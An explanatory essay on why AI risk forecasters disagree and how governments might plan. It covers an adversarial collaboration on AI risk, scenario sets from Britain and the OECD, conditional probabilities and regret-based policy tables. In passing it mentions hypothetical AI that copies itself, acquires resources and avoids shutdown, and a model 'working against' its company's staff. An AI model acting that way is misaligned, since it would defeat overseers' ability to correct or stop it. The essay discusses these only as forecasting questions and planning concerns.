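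It helps to know what kind of disagreement experts are having. Sarma and colleagues want experts to make clear whether they differ about facts, theoretical models or values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper, similarly sorts arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Rewriting the question can settle a dispute over definitions, and measuring something can settle a dispute over facts. A dispute over causes may have to wait until the rival models predict different things. Disputes over values should not affect a probability, though they can affect how people act on it.

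### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The best test of whether discussion can close such gaps is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and described it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

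Critics of the earlier tournament complained that participants barely engaged with one another. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's position. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did.

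The two groups' forecasts still hardly moved. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

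The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were weaker cruxes, though people often argue about them.

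Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The sceptics could still be persuaded, despite the small expected change. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would impress them, though theoretical arguments did not. The worried group would relax somewhat if years went by without such demonstrations.

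The two groups agreed far more about capability than about its consequences. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median year for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also reasoned from different starting points, neither of which is a forecast that anyone can score in 2030. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

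Other arguments about AI may be more productive, since this project covered 22 people whom the organisers had picked because they disagreed, and it was about catastrophe rather than dates. Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration elsewhere report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% called it complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory applies.

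### Whether to defer to people who know as much

If argument doesn't settle a dispute, a forecaster can still treat the other person's opinion as evidence. In the philosopher David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen holds that both should become much less confident, because neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. Philosophers call this conciliation. Opponents such as Thomas Kelly reply that one of the friends may have done the sum correctly, and that person's working is good evidence for the answer whatever the other friend says.

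A theorem by Robert Aumann seems to favour conciliation, but its conditions clearly don't hold for AI forecasters. Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must hold the same probability if they start with identical assumptions and their current probabilities are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the condition of identical starting assumptions is problematic. AI forecasters don't meet it because they differ on whether to compare AI to electricity or to a new species.

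It is also hard to say who counts as a peer. If the second friend had said $450, the first could reasonably have ignored the answer. One LEAP expert called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged", and someone who feels that way will not move towards the people who expect it. Yet if forecasters count only those who roughly agree with them as peers, they will never have to change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues found a sign of this in both groups, for whom one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their view of AI risk by 2030. The researchers think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would signal important news, and less because of conformity.

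Nobody has a long record of accurate ten-year AI forecasts, so a forecaster has little basis for claiming to be much better than an equally informed opponent, and some deference seems wise. The error identity also supports deference. If the experts who said 2028, 2040 and 2070 all move halfway towards their mean of 2046, they will say 2037, 2043 and 2058. The mean stays the same but the variance falls from 312 to 78, so their average squared error falls by 234 wherever the true date lies.

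The mean is still 2046, however, and just as wrong as before. Deference makes individual experts more accurate without improving the group's forecast, and it makes them look more certain than the evidence allows. A survey should therefore ask people for their own estimate before showing them anyone else's. Forecasters who defer should publish both the estimate they would have made alone and the one they hold after hearing everyone else's.

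## Writing scenarios and making decisions from them

Once forecasters have combined their estimates into a probability for some outcome, governments often use scenarios to decide how to respond. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to test how a plan would work in it. For example, a labour ministry that accepts a 20% chance of mass unemployment among office workers by 2031 knows roughly how much to spend on the risk. If its staff also work through a scenario, they may discover that hiring enough people to process unemployment claims would take two years.

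Official scenario writers often decline to give probabilities. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios and treats their likelihood as out of scope. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that doesn't represent the organisation's official views, does the same with four. This lets people who disagree about AI plan together, but a department that has the budget to prepare for only two of five scenarios still has to judge which ones matter most.

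### How the British government built its set

The Government Office for Science developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team picked five uncertainties that seemed important and hard to predict: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

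They then compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that made no sense. This goes quickly because a single contradictory pair of outcomes eliminates eight combinations (the other three uncertainties can each go two ways). Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

For the 2026 edition, the team added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily put people out of work. The team also scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, so choosing five of them now takes a lot of judgement.

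| AI progress to 2030 | British scenarios | OECD paper's scenarios, with the software tasks AI completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or slows | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Progress Stalls (4 hours); Progress Slows (2 days) |
| Continues | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Progress Continues (24 days) |
| Speeds up | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates (over a month) |

The British pairs show that scenarios can add to a capability forecast by describing different futures with similar AI. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but in Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks and an economic boom creates many new jobs. In Transformation Economy, similar AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad.

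The experts chose the five British scenarios for variety, so the fact that two of them have slow progress doesn't imply a 40% chance of it. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five scenarios that are meant to be diverse, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

None of the five British scenarios has very capable AI but low adoption, a combination close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The set generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, though it acknowledges that this may be wrong. A department that uses the set should probably write the missing scenario itself.

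### Early signs, and how quickly they go out of date

A set of scenarios is more useful if people can tell which one they are heading into. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues but considered a much wider range plausible. They also extended METR's time horizons in four ways to get the figures in the table. In Progress Stalls, the time horizon doubles only once more after GPT-5. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, in Progress Continues the doubling time stays at seven months, and in Progress Accelerates each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

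Some of these markers went out of date almost immediately. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and appeared in February 2026. By then, METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours, three times the Progress Stalls scenario's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

The Progress Slows marker of "2 days" is nearly out of date too. The paper counts days of 24 hours, so the marker means 48 hours of work. METR's November 2026 figure is about 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

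The other two markers are too close together to separate the two scenarios well. Twenty-four days is 576 hours and a month is about 730, only a third of a doubling more. Starting from 40 hours, AI would pass 730 hours in spring 2029 even at the old seven-month doubling time. AI could therefore reach the software marker for Progress Accelerates without any acceleration. The paper's figures for controlling a simulated robot arm, 2 days and over a month, separate the scenarios better.

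The dates in such scenarios also depend heavily on assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary". Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with none.

The slow British scenarios assume a higher level of capability, with AI writing nearly all code by 2030, but they may also be too cautious. In both, AI still can't make scientific breakthroughs on its own in 2030. Three months after their publication, OpenAI released an AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

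### One detailed story and the 11% problem

*AI 2027* follows a single path for most of its length, with dates and numbers at every step. Each step in such a scenario can look likely even when the whole story is unlikely. If ten independent steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because detail makes it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its event could happen only if the first group's event did too.

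The 11% figure is misleading if the steps depend on one another. If AI has already automated coding, it is more likely to automate research next. If the first step is 80% likely and each of the nine later steps is 95% likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50% chance. The person judging it should therefore estimate how likely each step is given the ones before it, instead of multiplying ten separate guesses.

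A scenario's ending is also more likely than the full scenario, because other paths can lead to the same ending. If the path described has an 11% chance, and five other paths to that ending have a 5% chance each, the ending has a 36% chance. Showing that *AI 2027* is improbable as written therefore doesn't show that superintelligence by 2028 is improbable.

The main argument for detail is that it exposes assumptions. To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to decide how many copies of a model would run, how fast they would think and how much they would speed up research, so a sceptic can object to a particular number. The detail also let them grade the scenario later, but the grades mostly cover benchmarks and company finances, so they are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. The British set is much harder to grade because its authors expect the real future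 to contain elements of all five scenarios.

Planners can use a varied set of scenarios to check whether a plan works in only one future, and a detailed story to find practical gaps, such as not having decided whom a company's staff should call if they find that a model is working against them.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They compare this to defence planning, in which officers who disagree about the likelihood of a war over Taiwan still prepare for one, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. They want governments to prepare for AI in the same way, starting with the futures they are least ready for.

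The review also advises governments to decide beforehand what evidence would make them reassess their plans. Its two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume AGI is far off.

If AI's 40-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around March 2027, though only at a 50% success rate. The AI-led share of research and development at Anthropic rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50% in January 2027.

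Sarma and colleagues do not want triggers to set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute their meaning once AI crosses them. But the same history suggests that governments will ignore a trigger if they can. One compromise is to set the procedure in advance and leave the response open, for example by requiring ministers to meet within 30 days and publish their reasons if they change nothing.

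The review discloses that the language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of its text. The researchers directed the models, then checked and revised the drafts. Because the drafts contained errors such as references to nonexistent papers, every co-author checked every citation. The researchers ask governments to monitor AI companies, including those that made these models. They noticed no consistent slant in the errors but accept that the models may share blind spots. The advice consists of arguments rather than new data, so readers can judge it for themselves.

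### Two policies in three futures

Suppose a government can either build an agency now to test AI systems and handle emergencies, or wait for a trigger before building it. The table gives invented figures for the total loss in each future, in billions of dollars, including the cost of the agency.

| Policy | Slow progress | AGI disrupts work | Runaway superintelligence | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
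| Build now | 30 | 50 | 150 | 30 |
| Wait for a trigger | 0 | 60 | 400 | 250 |

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does there than the better policy. Building now is $30 billion worse than waiting if progress is slow. Waiting is $10 billion worse than building now if AGI disrupts work, and $250 billion worse if superintelligence runs away. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should therefore build now, and it can decide this without estimating how likely each future is.

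Comparing expected losses requires a probability for each future. In the next table, three forecasters all give work-disrupting AGI a 35% chance but disagree about how likely the other two futures are.

| Chance of runaway superintelligence | Chance of slow progress | Expected loss, build now | Expected loss, wait | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 39 | 29 | Wait |
| 20% | 45% | 61 | 101 | Build now |
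| 50% | 15% | 97 | 221 | Build now |

Which policy is better depends on whether the chance of runaway superintelligence is above or below about 6%. If Erdil and Kokotajlo gave runaway superintelligence the same chances they give an intelligence explosion before 2029 (around 20% and more than 50%) and accepted these losses, they would choose the same policy, and the government would waste its time arguing about the 30 points between them. It would be more useful to argue with someone who puts the chance at 2%, because that person would choose the other policy.

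This conclusion depends on how well the agency works. If it reduces the loss from runaway superintelligence from $400 billion to just $350 billion, building now is better only when the chance of that future is above 20%. Whether the chance is 20% or 50% then matters again. People who want to settle the policy question may learn more by studying whether the agency would help than by refining their timelines.

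Minimising the largest regret still favours building now in this case, but the rule ignores how likely each scenario is. It would give the same answer if runaway superintelligence had a one-in-a-million chance, so anyone could justify an expensive policy by adding a terrible enough scenario. Sarma and colleagues make a similar objection to the argument that preparing too much is always safer than preparing too little.

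Some measures are worthwhile however likely each scenario is. If a $2 billion testing team prevented $3 billion of ordinary AI failures when progress was slow, and more in the other scenarios, it would be better than waiting in all of them. The review lists technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and the tracking of trends as measures of this kind. But strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if dangerous AI is coming soon.

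### When triggers fire too late

An agency takes time to build, so the trigger for building it has to come well before the AI it warns of. Suppose the government wants to be ready when AI can complete month-long software tasks (about 173 working hours) half the time, and building the agency takes 18 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 32-fold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was already at about that level. If they double every seven months, the trigger could be set at 29 hours. The best models had passed that too by November 2026, so a government that has not yet started building is late on either assumption.

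A government can gain time by doing the slow work in advance. If it passed the law and hired the core staff now, and the rest took only three months, it could set the trigger at 97 hours even with the faster doubling. Sarma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to unemployment. Governments can wait for job losses before they pay out more, but setting up the insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work.

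A trigger can also fail because nobody can measure whether it has been met. For six months of 2026, METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have tripled in that period. Measurements can also be revised. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about five weeks of progress at the same rate, which hardly matters for a forecast, but it could put a model back below a threshold it had officially crossed.

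It is therefore safer to use several signs and check them often. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for the next 36 months, uses AI to gather news about its signals, and human experts review the results. Sarma and colleagues also think yearly assessments would be too slow if AGI arrived in the late 2020s. They admit that people may then have to make the most important decisions before they have the evidence.

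Acting early is costly if progress turns out to be slow. The review warns that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and restrict defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count products that people never built. The $30 billion in the first table covers these losses as well as the agency's budget, and it may be the hardest number in the table to estimate.

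### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. If investors believe that AGI is coming by 2030, they pay for more chips and data centres, which may bring it closer. If they expect a long wait, they may withdraw their money and delay AGI.

Moore's law is the best-known precedent for a forecast influencing what it predicts. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies that fell behind it expected to lose to those that kept up. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This effect is not always harmful, since the forecast helped chipmakers and their suppliers coordinate. But when a forecast comes true, the forecaster may have helped cause the outcome.

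A warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks a serious AI disaster has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and that the government is equally likely to do either. The overall forecast is 20%. A minister who sees only that number can't tell that acting would cut the risk by two-thirds. If the government acts and no disaster follows, critics may call the warning a false alarm, although the outcome doesn't test the 30% estimate, which assumed the government would do nothing.

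The British scenarios avoid part of this problem by leaving out any new action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. Forecasters can do something similar by publishing both conditional figures, 30% and 10%, along with the overall one. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, including estimates of how AGI dates would change under different levels of investment or international agreements.
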